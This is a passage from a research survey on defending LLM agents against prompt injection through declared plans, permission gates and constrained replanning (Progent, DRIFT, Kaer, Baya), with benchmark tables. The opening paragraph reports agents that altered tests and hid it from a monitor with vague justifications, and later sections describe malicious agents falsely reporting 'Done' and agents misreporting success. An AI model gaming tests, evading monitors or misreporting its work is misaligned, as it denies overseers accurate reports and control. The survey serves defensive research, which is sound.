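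The five runs that escaped detection show that an agent could hide cheating without an elaborate lie, since a vague sentence of more than 20 characters satisfies the harness. In three, the agent changed a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, it also changed its own code and gave a general reason. Bobadilla and colleagues cite research in which agents that knew about a monitor made it much less reliable. Researchers could test for this directly by telling agents that reviewers read the reasons and penalise cheating, then measuring whether the agents stop cheating or only stop admitting it.

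## Changing the plan while the task is running

A gate that rejects undeclared calls works well only if the declaration covers everything the task turns out to need. Suppose the invoice agent has declared that it will search the inbox, pay up to 400 euros and email Dana. The search finds a message from Brook Plumbing that has no invoice attached and asks customers to download their invoices from a new billing portal. The plan has no step for opening a portal. Nobody is attacking the agent, and a human assistant would open the portal. But a program written in advance would stop because it finds no amount to extract, and a gate would block the visit to the portal as an undeclared call.

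The agent could write a new plan, as Microsoft's `re_declare` setting requires after an undeclared call, but it would do so after reading the email. If nothing restricts the new plan, the agent can declare, just before each action, a plan that permits that action. It then works like a ReAct loop with a declaration added before each step, and every run conforms to its plan, including runs that an attacker's email has steered.

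A plan that can change during a task constrains the agent only as much as the limits on those changes do. Designers can limit what the planner reads before it revises the plan, limit the kinds of changes it can make, and require approval for some changes.

### Separating the plan from the policy

Xiang and colleagues describe a general architecture for agents that revise their plans. An orchestrator, usually a language model, turns the user's task into a plan and a policy. An approver, usually also a model, reviews both and can ask the user questions. The executor, another model, reads the plan and proposes a tool call. The enforcer, which can be ordinary software or a model, checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, it runs and the executor gets the result; otherwise the executor gets the refusal. In both cases the executor reports back to the orchestrator, which can change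 the plan, the policy or both before the next round.

For the invoice, the plan might list the search, the payment and the email, while the policy lets the agent read anything from Brook Plumbing, pay the firm at most 400 euros and write only to Dana. When the invoice turns out to be in Brook Plumbing's portal, the orchestrator adds a step to the plan. The policy already covers the portal, so it can stay as it is. If the policy had covered only the inbox, the orchestrator would have to loosen the policy too, and the approver would have to judge whether the task justified that.

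In this architecture, the enforcer applies only the policy and never compares a call with the plan, so the plan is advisory. Replanning is therefore fairly safe, because the policy's limits on harm apply whichever plan is current. To hold the agent to its plan as well, the orchestrator would have to write the plan's steps into the policy, and every change to the plan would then also change the policy.

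The case for replanning rests on examples. In one, a user asks for last week's sales from a company's billing service, and the service replies that a newer address has replaced the one in the plan, which no longer exists. An agent held to its first plan can only repeat the failing call. In another, a coding agent has to repair failing tests, and each repair changes which test fails next, so nobody could write out the steps beforehand. The permissions a task needs can also be hard to list in advance. If a service crashes only in production, the evidence may be in a log file that the agent learns about halfway through the investigation.

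A planner could instead write branches into the plan, such as "if there is no attachment, look for a portal". Xiang and colleagues accept that this works for a few foreseeable problems. But nobody can list every error in advance, and a branch that depends on outside data has the same weakness as the payment cap in the invoice program.

They also argue that fixed rules cannot make every decision about a revision. Software can check that a new web address is well formed, but not whether visiting it serves the user's task. For such judgements they would use a language model and show it as little as possible, giving it a structured description of the proposed change but never the email that prompted it. In some cases even a perfect model would have to ask the user, because only the user knows, for example, which emails count as "urgent". They support these positions with scenarios, not experiments.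 The scenarios show that some tasks need replanning, but not how common such tasks are.

### Permissions that can grow, and plans that can absorb new steps

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose policy changes as the agent learns more. A language model reads the user's task and writes the first policy, a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows. After each call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need an update. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

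Ordinary software compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If C(P) is the set of single calls that P allows, the proposal is a narrowing when

C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be satisfied, tests this for all possible arguments. Narrowings take effect immediately, and expansions wait for approval. When the invoice agent reads about the portal, the model proposes a rule that allows opening it, which is an expansion. Once the portal shows a bill for 380 euros, the model proposes to allow a transfer of exactly that amount, which is a narrowing. If planted text persuaded the model to allow something new, the solver would flag that as an expansion too.

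This guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. It does not correct a first policy that was too broad, because the solver also accepts a narrowing based on false information. C(P) contains individual calls, so the policy does not fix their order or number. Progent, like KAIJU, therefore does not hold the agent to a declared run.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion about the same. However, the approver accepted every expansion in that test, so the solver's verdicts had no effect. The result shows that a model can write good policies and a gate can apply them, but it does not test the guarantee. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole run, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion.

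Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that a user would seldom have to decide anything. The figure probably makes the design look better than it is, because Shi and colleagues allowed harmless read-only tools from the start and, by Xiang and colleagues' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning. An agent that debugs software would probably ask the user more often.

Xiang and colleagues object that Progent gives unfiltered tool results to the model that rewrites the policy. Their description leaves out the solver check, which addresses part of the objection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticises Progent for relying on the wording of a prompt to keep updates safe, and recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent's, evaluate them. Either way, much depends on the approver, since a user who accepts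 every request gives up the guarantee.

In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a planner writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist for the arguments of each call, before the agent reads any outside material. A validator compares every proposed call with the sequence and the checklist. If the agent departs from the sequence, it can still call tools that only read. If the tool changes data or contacts someone, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If the call fits, it runs and joins the plan. Otherwise, the system asks the user. A third component removes from tool results any instructions that conflict with the user's request.

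Under these rules, the invoice agent could open the portal straight away. If the portal had its own payment button, a request to press it would go to the judging model. The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, adding one component at a time. The test counted a call as refused if the validator needed the user's approval for it.

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
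|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that the validator can extend | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Letting the plan grow recovered about 15 of the 20 points lost with the fixed plan. Six tasks out of 97 could account for only about six of those 20 points, so most of the loss probably came from the planner's mistakes, such as a missing step or an overly strict checklist. A better planner might lose less with a fixed plan. Fixed and extendable plans did about equally well on tasks with one or two steps, but fixed plans did much worse on longer tasks.

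DRIFT also makes agreement between plan and action harder to interpret. It adds every accepted departure to the plan, so the finished run matches the final plan. To check whether the agent did what it first said, an auditor needs the original sequence and the list of additions. Xiang and colleagues also point out that language models both judge the departures and clean the tool results, so hostile text may still influence the outcome.

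### Replanning from a fixed list of reasons

In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) keep all text from the agents away from the planner. Kaer shares several authors with ACE, the system whose planner invents the tools it needs. It coordinates a team of specialised agents. A planner divides the task into subtasks, and the orchestrator, which is ordinary software, gives them to the agents one after another. The researchers trust the planner, the orchestrator and the tools, but treat any agent as possibly malicious.

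The user first chooses which capabilities the task may use, such as reading mail or making payments. A registry records what each agent can do and which other agents may receive its output. The planner then writes a minimal plan and doesn't try to foresee problems. For the invoice, it might be this:

```
1. Mail agent:     get the amount and account from Brook Plumbing's March invoice
2. Payment agent:  pay the invoice        (uses the output of 1)
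3. Mail agent:     tell Dana              (uses the output of 2)
```

The orchestrator accepts a plan only if it meets four conditions:

- each agent offers the capabilities that its subtask grants it
- the user's choice covers those capabilities
- each output goes only to agents that may receive it
- a later subtask uses every output except the last

While a subtask runs, a gateway blocks any tool outside that subtask's capabilities. The gateway does not check the arguments of a call, so it would let the payment agent transfer 3,800 euros.

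When the mail agent finds no invoice, it reports a failure and picks the reason from a fixed list. Kaer's list has 13 reasons, including "endpoint access denied", "capability not granted" and "information not found". Agents can report 12 of them, and the software adds the 13th when an agent never reports back. The planner receives the reason but none of the agent's text. Even if the agent can combine the 12 reasons freely, it can send at most 4,095 different messages, and none of them can contain a web address or an instruction. The agent also writes notes on its progress, but the orchestrator shows these only to the same agent, if it tries the subtask again.

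The planner has to build its repair from seven operators.

| Operator | What it does to a subtask |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs it again |
| Revise directive | Gives it a new instruction |
| Rescope | Changes its capabilities |
| Reassign | Gives it to another agent |
| Insert | Adds a new one |
| Prune | Removes it |
| Rewire | Adds or removes its dependence on an earlier one |

Each reason comes with suggested operators. For "information not found", one suggestion is to add a subtask that locates the source. The planner could therefore write:

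```
INSERT at 1:   mail agent, "Find out where Brook Plumbing publishes its invoices"
REASSIGN 2:    web agent, with permission to browse
REWIRE 1 -> 2: the web agent receives the output of the mail agent
```

The original first subtask is now the second, and the web agent carries it out. The mail agent passes the portal's address to the web agent as data, so the planner can route the work without reading the address.

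The orchestrator applies the operators to a copy of the plan and tests the copy against the same four conditions. It rejects any change to a completed subtask. If a repair needed web browsing and the user had not allowed it, the orchestrator would ask for permission. If the user refused, it would reject the repair and any repeat of it for the same failure. The planner gets the reasons for a rejection and can try again. A limit on repairs keeps a task from looping forever, and when the repairs run out, the task ends without a result.

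The four conditions protect permissions but do little to ensure that the plan still serves its purpose. None of them limits the number of payments. For a temporary fault, the first suggested repair is to run the subtask again, which could pay the plumber twice if the money had left before the connection failed. The planner can also rewrite the instruction of any unfinished subtask, so a repaired plan may have little in common with the one the user first saw, although every version stays within the capabilities the user allowed.

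### What Kaer gained and lost

Mallick and colleagues found no benchmark whose tasks were designed to require replanning, so they built one, called Cintra. Each of its 14 tasks has an obstacle that appears only during the work. In five, an agent or tool fails, as when a shop's website limits how many pages one visitor can load. In another five, the necessary steps are unknown at the start. In the remaining four, the location or format of the data is unknown. One of these asks for a quarterly revenue figure that is only on an investor web page.

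For the attack trials, the researchers replaced the agent that reads files with a malicious one that pursued one of 14 aims, such as getting the team to skip a necessary step. They ran each task five times without an attacker (70 runs) and each of 164 task-aim pairings five times with one (820 runs).

They compared Kaer with two other systems. Magentic-One has no defence, and its orchestrator replans after every agent's reply, choosing the next agent and writing its instruction. ControlValve comes from *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026). Before the work begins, it fixes a grammar of which agents may follow one another and a set of rules for the instructions they receive. If a check fails, ControlValve can pick another agent, but only within the grammar.

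Mallick and colleagues see no easy way to make ControlValve more flexible. A grammar loose enough to cover every possible repair would restrict very little, and a system that rewrote the grammar after each reply would revert to a ReAct loop.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attacker and the percentage of attack trials in which the attacker failed. One version of Kaer let agents explain a failure in their own words, to measure what the fixed list contributes.

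| System | GPT-5.6-sol: tasks | Attacks stopped | GPT-5.6-terra: tasks | Attacks stopped | DeepSeek-v4-pro: tasks | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4 | 35.0 | 78.6 | 47.8 | 84.3 | 50.1 |
| ControlValve | 54.3 | 69.8 | 34.3 | 80.4 | 54.3 | 78.7 |
| ControlValve, grammar only | 75.7 | 42.2 | 68.6 | 59.1 | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| Kaer, free-text reasons | 74.3 | 75.7 | 60.0 | 76.3 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
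| Kaer | 64.3 | 92.3 | 65.7 | 88.0 | 41.4 | 79.9 |

Magentic-One, which replans freely, completed the most tasks and stopped the fewest attacks on every model. ControlValve failed many tasks because its rules rejected steps that became necessary only during the run. Kaer stopped the most attacks on every model, and on the two GPT models it also completed more tasks than ControlValve. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, Kaer's lead in security shrank to about a point, and it completed fewer tasks than any other system.

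On both GPT models, Kaer solved the same eight tasks and seldom completed the other six. Most of those six depended on something an agent had seen, such as where some data was stored, which it cannot convey with the fixed reasons. Free-text reasons raised task completion on GPT-5.6-sol by ten points but let through about three times as many attacks, 199 compared with 63. On GPT-5.6-terra, free text did not help, though the difference was only four runs out of 70.

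These results probably favour Kaer, since its designers wrote the benchmark and aimed the attacks at replanning, the part of the system they had hardened. Fourteen tasks are also too few to measure small differences reliably.

In the attack that worked best against Kaer on the GPT models, the malicious agent skipped its work and reported success with a message such as "Done". The attack needed no planted instruction. On GPT-5.6-sol, it succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer and in none against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads the replies. Kaer replans only after a reported failure, so it depends on agents to report their own failures.

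Honest agents don't always report their work accurately. With DeepSeek-v4-pro and no attacker, agents reported success on every subtask in about a third of the runs that ended in a wrong result. A system that never reads the agents' replies cannot detect this mismatch.

Mallick and colleagues therefore added an output check. After each reported success, a language model compares the output with the instruction and either accepts it or rejects it with reasons from the same fixed list. Text in the output might influence this model, but the model could still only accept the work or give a reason that the agent could have reported itself.

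They tested the check in a separate experiment in which the malicious agent always reported success. Without the check, Kaer stopped 86.6% of attacks on GPT-5.6-sol and 87.0% on GPT-5.6-terra. With it, Kaer stopped 96.8% on both. The higher starting figures of 92.3% and 88.0% come from the main comparison, in which the malicious agent could report either success or failure, whichever served its aim. The gain of about ten points was therefore measured only against an agent that always reported success.

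The check also helped when nobody was attacking. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, completed runs rose from 29 to 38 out of 70. With the GPT models, where false reports of success were rare, the number of completed runs stayed about the same.

### When a plan is worth keeping

These systems govern how an agent may change its plan. Researchers studied whether it should long before language models. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The agents worked in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear.

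Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they dropped plans that could no longer succeed.

In those experiments, reconsidering cost time. If a language model can write a new plan in seconds, that reason for commitment largely disappears, and Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out what is left. In this model, something breaks partway through a task, and the agent can patch the plan, write a new one or give up. The three choices are worth:

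- patch: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·D_R(d)
- new plan: V − c_P − σ·D_P
- give up: W

V is the value of finishing the task with the best plan still available, and d is the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. Δ is the quality lost by patching the plan instead of writing a new one, and c_R and c_P are the costs of producing the patch and the new plan. D_R and D_P are the numbers of actions by which the patched plan and the new plan differ from the old one. The stability price σ is the burden that each unit of change puts on other people, such as a user who approved the old plan or colleagues who rely on it. W is the value of the alternative, which may be handing the task to a person.

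If giving up is the worst option, the agent should patch as long as

Δ(d) + c_R(d) + σ·D_R(d) < c_P + σ·D_P

The left side grows with the damage and the right side is constant. Tewari also assumes that patching a completely broken plan is no better than replacing it, once the loss of quality is counted. There is then at most one damage threshold, below which patching is best and above which a new plan is best. If σ is high enough, patching is best at every level of damage. When a new plan is worth less than W, the agent should patch light damage and give up after heavy damage.

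In an example using Tewari's illustrative settings, a plan has 30 actions left and 12 of them are affected. Patching has a penalty of 2.0 for computation and 2.0 for lost quality, while a new plan has a total penalty of 3.0, so the agent should replan. The result changes if each changed action also adds 0.25 for its effect on others. The patch changes 3 actions, which raises its total to about 4.8, and the new plan changes 24, which raises its total to 9.0, so the agent should patch. The agent should switch from patching to replanning once 10 of the 30 actions are affected without this stability penalty, and once 20 are affected with it.

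If the model has no penalty for making a new plan and σ is zero, the optimal policy is to replan at every disturbance. Without that penalty, the only reason to keep the old plan is that other people rely on it. This reason applies to a bound plan, because someone has approved it and each changed step may need another review. But if the user rereads the entire plan after any revision, a patch takes as much review as a new plan, so review effort favours patching only when it grows with the number of changes.

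Tewari proved these results and tested them by computer, but ran no experiments with agents and chose the settings for illustration. The results broadly agree with a benchmark of travel-planning agents that Tewari cites, in which repair methods kept 86–92% of an itinerary and full replanning kept 57–65%. No single strategy was always best in that benchmark. Tewari also assumes that the reported damage is real, so the model does not help when an attacker has invented the problem.

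How far a failure spreads depends on how the plan's actions are linked. If one random action breaks in a chain of 30, the agent must recheck 15.5 actions on average. If the same 30 actions form three independent chains of ten, it must recheck only 5.5. With the settings above and no stability penalty, the agent should make a new plan after an average break in the first case and patch the existing plan in the second.

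Each step of the invoice plan depends on the one before it, and the first step failed, so by this count the whole plan is damaged. Tewari treats the count as a worst case, because the later steps still work if a substitute yields the same result. If the portal supplies the amount and the account number, the agent needs to replace only the search and can keep the transfer and the email to Dana.

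## Which tasks can be planned in advance, and what binding costs

Binding an agent to its first plan does no harm if that plan is good enough. How often it is good enough depends on the task and on how much information the planner can have about its tools before work begins.

### How many tasks allow a complete plan

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should write a program before they open any page and then run it. They checked how many tasks in WebArena allow this. WebArena's tasks take place on six simulated sites, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. For each task, they asked whether a planner given only the user's request and full documentation of the site's functions could write the program.

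| Label | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A static program is enough | 81% (699) | Add the best noise-cancelling headphones under 200 dollars to the cart |
| A fixed program is enough, but a model must read text along the way | 19% (161) | Delete negative reviews |
| The agent must replan | None | Read my emails and do everything they ask |

The last example is not from WebArena, where no such task was found. The total of 860 exceeds WebArena's 812 tasks, probably because a task that spans two sites counts under both. The invoice task belongs in the middle row because a model has to find the amount and account number in an email.

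Piet and colleagues labelled the tasks themselves and did not run an agent. One of six annotators labelled each site's tasks, and then all six discussed the labels until they agreed, so they did not measure how often independent annotators would disagree.

They also assumed that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of documented functions, which few real sites do. WebArena's forum, Postmill, offers 16 functions to other software, enough for only 33% of its 129 tasks. Without such functions, an agent has to click, type and scroll. A click on the same spot may open a product on one page and delete an item on another, so nobody can plan the clicks before seeing the pages.

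The labels also show only that a suitable program exists, not that a model would write it. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a user asks for "furnture". A ReAct agent would see the empty search result and correct the spelling, while a program might search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop. The 81% is therefore an upper limit on what static programs could do.

Many of the results on bound plans come from the AgentDojo benchmark, where *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only 6 tasks out of 97 that need replanning. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, the two necessary calls are obvious from the request. Li, Wen and colleagues regard the lack of tasks that need replanning as a flaw in the benchmark, because a defence that forces agents to keep their first plan can look secure there without losing much usefulness.

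One benchmark has 60 tasks, all of which need replanning. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each requires the agent to follow a genuine instruction found along the way, such as a request to log in before checkout. CaMeL and DRIFT lost much of their task success on these tasks because they depend on the initial plan. Progent also did much worse, because writing the right permissions is harder when there are more tools.

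The two teams differ in how they count the tasks that can be planned in advance. Piet and colleagues ask whether a well-informed planner could have foreseen the steps. If the site's documentation mentions that checkout requires a login, the program can log in first. An agent without that documentation learns about the login only when it reaches the page. Some of the apparent need for replanning therefore comes from a lack of information about the tools.

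Better documentation would not help with everything. One task that Mallick and colleagues wrote to test Kaer is to repair a failing software build in which fixing each error exposes the next. Documentation can explain what a compiler does, but not which errors a particular project contains. The invoice agent also could not have learned from documentation that Brook Plumbing had moved its bills to a portal.

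Nobody has measured how common such tasks are in everyday use. The shares of 0%, 6% and 100% come from tasks that three teams chose to write for benchmarks. Benchmark designers tend to write tasks with a definite answer that software can check, and those are easier than most to plan.

### Building the interface first

Several of the researchers who produced the WebArena labels then built Baya, an agent of the kind they had recommended. Baya turns each request into a Python program (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*).

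Before Baya can work on a site, someone has to build an interface to it, which the team did by hand for four of the WebArena sites. They started with the functions each site already offered to other software and corrected the documentation. They then wrote browser scripts for actions that were possible only through the site's pages, such as replying on the forum. The interface lists each function's inputs and outputs, what must be true before the call, what the call changes and which errors it can return. Much of this was missing from the official documentation. For example, the shop's documentation marks product options as optional, but adding clothing to the cart fails without a size and a colour.

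When a request arrives, a coding agent searches the list of functions, reads the details of those it needs and writes the program. It has to search because GitLab alone has 1,028 functions, too many to put in every prompt. The agent also writes tests that run the program against invented responses. It has no network access, so nothing on the live site can influence the program it writes. A separate process then runs the program on the site.

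If the program fails, the coding agent can revise it up to three times. The agent sees the old program and an error message such as "Invalid filter field: category", but none of the site's content. This method is similar to Kaer's fixed list of reasons but looser, because the messages can use ordinary words as long as trusted code produces them. A function that repeated a user's text in its error message would break the protection, and Chow and colleagues assume that no function does this.

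Baya binds each attempt to its own program, but a revision can change the whole program, so later attempts are not bound to the first. If a program paid the plumber and then failed to email Dana, the revised version would have to leave out the payment to avoid paying twice.

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ReAct agents on 581 WebArena tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. One ReAct agent used only the browser. The other could also call the sites' functions and had the same documentation and advice about each site as Baya. They also tested an earlier version of Baya that wrote its plan in JSON instead of Python. A fixed engine ran that plan using a limited set of operations for filtering, looping and branching.

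| Design | Tasks completed | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, browser only | 55.1% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |
| ReAct, browser and functions | 66.7% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Baya, earlier JSON version | 59.0% | 82 seconds | $0.73 |
| Baya | 77.8% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |

The 59.0% comes from adding up the results for each site and model.

The researchers tested security separately, using 84 attacks planted on GitLab and Postmill and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-5.6 Luna. No attack led Baya to take a step towards the attacker's goal. On average, 16.2% of attacks led the ReAct agent with the functions to take such a step, and 25.5% led the browser-only agent to do so. Few attacks reached their final goal with either of these agents. Baya restricts only which actions run, so it does not protect against text that misleads the program into choosing the wrong product.

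### How much of the gain comes from binding

Giving the ReAct agent the functions raised its success by 11.6 points, and replacing it with Baya added another 11.1, so the interface and the binding appear to contribute about equally overall. The gain from binding looks less general when the results are split by site. The table lists Postmill separately and combines the other three sites.

| Model | Postmill: ReAct with functions | Postmill: Baya | Other sites: ReAct with functions | Other sites: Baya |
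|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.7% | 84.0% | 63.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.5% | 86.8% | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.4% | 83.0% | 76.4% | 70.5% |

Outside Postmill, Baya was far ahead of the ReAct agent with Claude, level with Gemini and behind with GPT-5.6 Luna. Excluding Postmill cuts its lead across the three models from 11 points to about 4. Much of the overall lead therefore comes from that one site, where the functions didn't help the ReAct agent with any model. Chow and colleagues suggest that the ReAct agent mixed browser actions and functions inconsistently because it had both to choose from.

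Reactive agents sometimes did better because a site's own pages offered a shortcut. To reorder an item in the shop, a person opens the order history and clicks "Reorder". A program that uses the shop's functions has to find the customer's orders, identify the item, create a cart, add the item, fill in the addresses and submit the order, and each extra step can fail.

The earlier version of Baya is the best evidence that binding alone doesn't improve results. It also fixed the plan before seeing the site, yet it completed fewer tasks than the unbound agent with the functions. Python raised its completion rate by almost 19 points, probably because shopping tasks need code that can go through many pages of results and filter or rank them. The benefit seems to come from letting a model write and test a real program. Chow and colleagues did not test whether the same coding agent would do even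 better if it could look at live results while it worked, a comparison that would isolate the effect of binding.

The earlier version took 82 seconds per task, slightly less than the ReAct agent with functions, so fixing a plan in advance need not be slow. Baya spends most of its 327 seconds writing and testing code. Users who repeat a task could reuse the program and avoid most of the delay, but the experiment measured only new tasks.

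Baya's programs also called a model less often than the WebArena labels suggest. Piet and colleagues judged that about 16% of tasks on these four sites need a model to read text, but only 11 of 627 programs called one. Most of the other programs for such tasks could presumably manage with exact or approximate text matching. Some may have failed because of this matching, since a search for "small" misses a complaint about tight ear cups.

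The 581 tasks are also easier to plan for than real requests, because the researchers removed 42 tasks that were vague or impossible to complete reliably and all 31 that involved more than one site. They accept that ReAct is still the better choice on sites that change often, for tasks that require exploration, and for work across many sites when nobody has built an interface for some of them.

### Plans made of clicks

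Without such an interface, an agent can still write a full plan, but the plan consists of clicks on pages it has not seen. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compared an agent of this kind with WebArena's standard step-by-step agent on all 812 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini for both. The planning agent saw the first page, wrote a numbered list of actions and then received that list in every later prompt. No software enforced the list, so the plan was advisory.

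The step-by-step agent completed 38.41% of tasks and the planning agent 36.29%, too small a gap to show that either is better. On the 794 tasks for which the researchers had recorded how people did them, the step-by-step agent carried out 82% of the human steps on average, and the planner 58%. After leaving the human route, the step-by-step agent returned to it in 36% of cases and the planner in 31%. The planner took 20 steps per task, the step-by-step agent 15, and people about 8.

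One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The planner's list had no step for switching the map to walking directions. A person would see that the map was set to another means of transport and change it, but the planner had seen only the first page and seems to have assumed that the walking time would be shown.

The planner did better on a measure that Shahnovsky and Dror call element accuracy, which compares the action an agent announces at a step with the action that runs. The two matched in about 90% of the planner's steps and 82% of the other agent's. These figures are lower than the 98–99% that Wang found for poker decisions, but some of the mismatches were formatting errors. In one case, the agent announced that it would scroll down but wrote the command in a form the harness did not accept, so nothing happened. The measure does not distinguish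 such failures from cases where the agent changed course.

Shahnovsky and Dror recommend full plans for sites with predictable page layouts, such as online shops and company accounting systems. They recommend step-by-step planning for sites whose state changes unpredictably, such as a dashboard that tracks software being installed. The advice is plausible but rests mostly on argument. Their success figures for individual sites contradict the differences they report for online shops and maps, and are consistent only with the reported advantage of full plans on the forum.

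The quality of the interface may explain why other studies of planning on the web disagree. Plans written in terms of functions such as "search the products" did well in Baya. Oota and colleagues enforced fixed plans that worked through web pages, and these matched or beat advisory plans almost everywhere except on WebArena. A planner can rely on a function in advance because it has the same effect whatever the page looks like.

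### Gates that enforce rules instead of plans

Developers can restrict an agent without fixing its plan by blocking only the actions that break a rule. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with much tighter control on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, the agent must verify the customer's identity before it changes any records.

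The tighter control was a state machine, software that moves the conversation through fixed phases such as greeting, verification, planning and execution. Each phase allows only certain tools. In the planning phase, the model lists its tasks. The software sorts the list by built-in rules and shows it to the model at every turn of the execution phase. The agent can't enter the closing phase until the list is empty. This comes close to holding the agent to its declared plan, except that the software may reorder the plan.

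The lighter control was a gate on write actions, meaning calls that change the bank's records. If the agent attempted such a call before verifying the customer, the gate blocked it and returned an instruction to verify first. The agent could otherwise use all its tools in any order. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro when the researchers supplied the relevant bank documents.

| Design | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Share of tasks completed | Model cost per task |
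|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Gate on writes | 0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

None of the 467 write calls ran before verification when the gate was on. The state machine cut task success by more than half without reducing unauthorised writes. Its software inferred the current phase from a few recorded facts and could get it wrong. The identity check applied only in the execution phase, so a write could bypass it if the software had assigned the wrong phase. The share of the model's writes with the right arguments also fell from 72% to 53%.

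This result is a reason for caution about controlling every stage of an agent's work, but it does not show which part of the state machine lowered success, because the phases, the task list and the limits on retries all changed at once. With the same documents supplied, the state machine also significantly lowered success for three of the four other models that Lim and colleagues tested.

The gate scored about three tasks higher than no restriction, but repeating an experiment with the same settings changed the results by about as much, so the higher score is not evidence that the gate helps the agent finish tasks. The safety gain is also smaller than it looks, because the unrestricted model made an unauthorised write in only four tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 41.7% of tasks under the same conditions, but the researchers did not test the gate on it.

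Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a clearer benefit on 50 simulated airline tasks. The airline's software carries out any properly formed request, including a cancellation that company policy forbids. In 78% of the failures without gates, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no reason to try again.

They added four gates, each a short program that reads the airline's database and checks a call against one rule. For example, a cancellation goes through only if the fare type, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken make the booking eligible. If a call breaks the rule, the agent is told why and can try something else.

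Task success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with three times as many runs. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. The improvement for GPT-4o-mini was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, and the small rise in the other 24 could be chance. A blocked cancellation left the booking intact, so the agent could still complete the task.

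The gates were sometimes wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage must match the customer's allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate blocked 40 calls that the agent should have made, and task success rose when the researchers removed it. Overall, a fifth of the blocks were mistakes, and nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Even a simple hand-written policy in ordinary software therefore needs testing against correct behaviour before anyone relies on it.

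A correct block doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. The gates gave no benefit in a simulated shop whose own software already refused forbidden changes. Successful runs there fell from 40 of 64 to 37, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls that the shop would have accepted.

Enforcing a plan is harder than enforcing a fixed rule like the cancellation rule, which is right for every customer, because a plan is written for one task and may be wrong for it. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 of 97 legitimate tasks by enforcing rules about where data came from. A gate that also refused every unplanned call would block tasks whose plans left out a necessary call.

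### What approvals cost people

A blocked action doesn't have to be a failure, since the software can ask a person to approve it. The cost then moves from the agent's success rate to the person's time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two ways to measure this. Let v be the number of calls in a run that the security policy could not clear by itself, each of which needs an approval. Then:

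- human approval load = the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completed
- TCR@k = the share of all tasks that the agent completed with v at most k

TCR@0 (task completion rate at zero approvals) counts tasks the agent finished without any help, and TCR@∞ allows unlimited approvals. If a policy requires approval for any payment to an account number found in an email, the invoice task counts towards TCR@1 but not TCR@0.

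Many tests of secure agents compare a protected agent's TCR@0 with an unprotected agent's TCR@∞. Kolluri and colleagues object that this counts every approval request as a failure for the protected agent and ignores the approvals that a careful user would demand of the unprotected one. Some of the failures blamed on provenance checks may be tasks that the protected agent could have completed with one approval.

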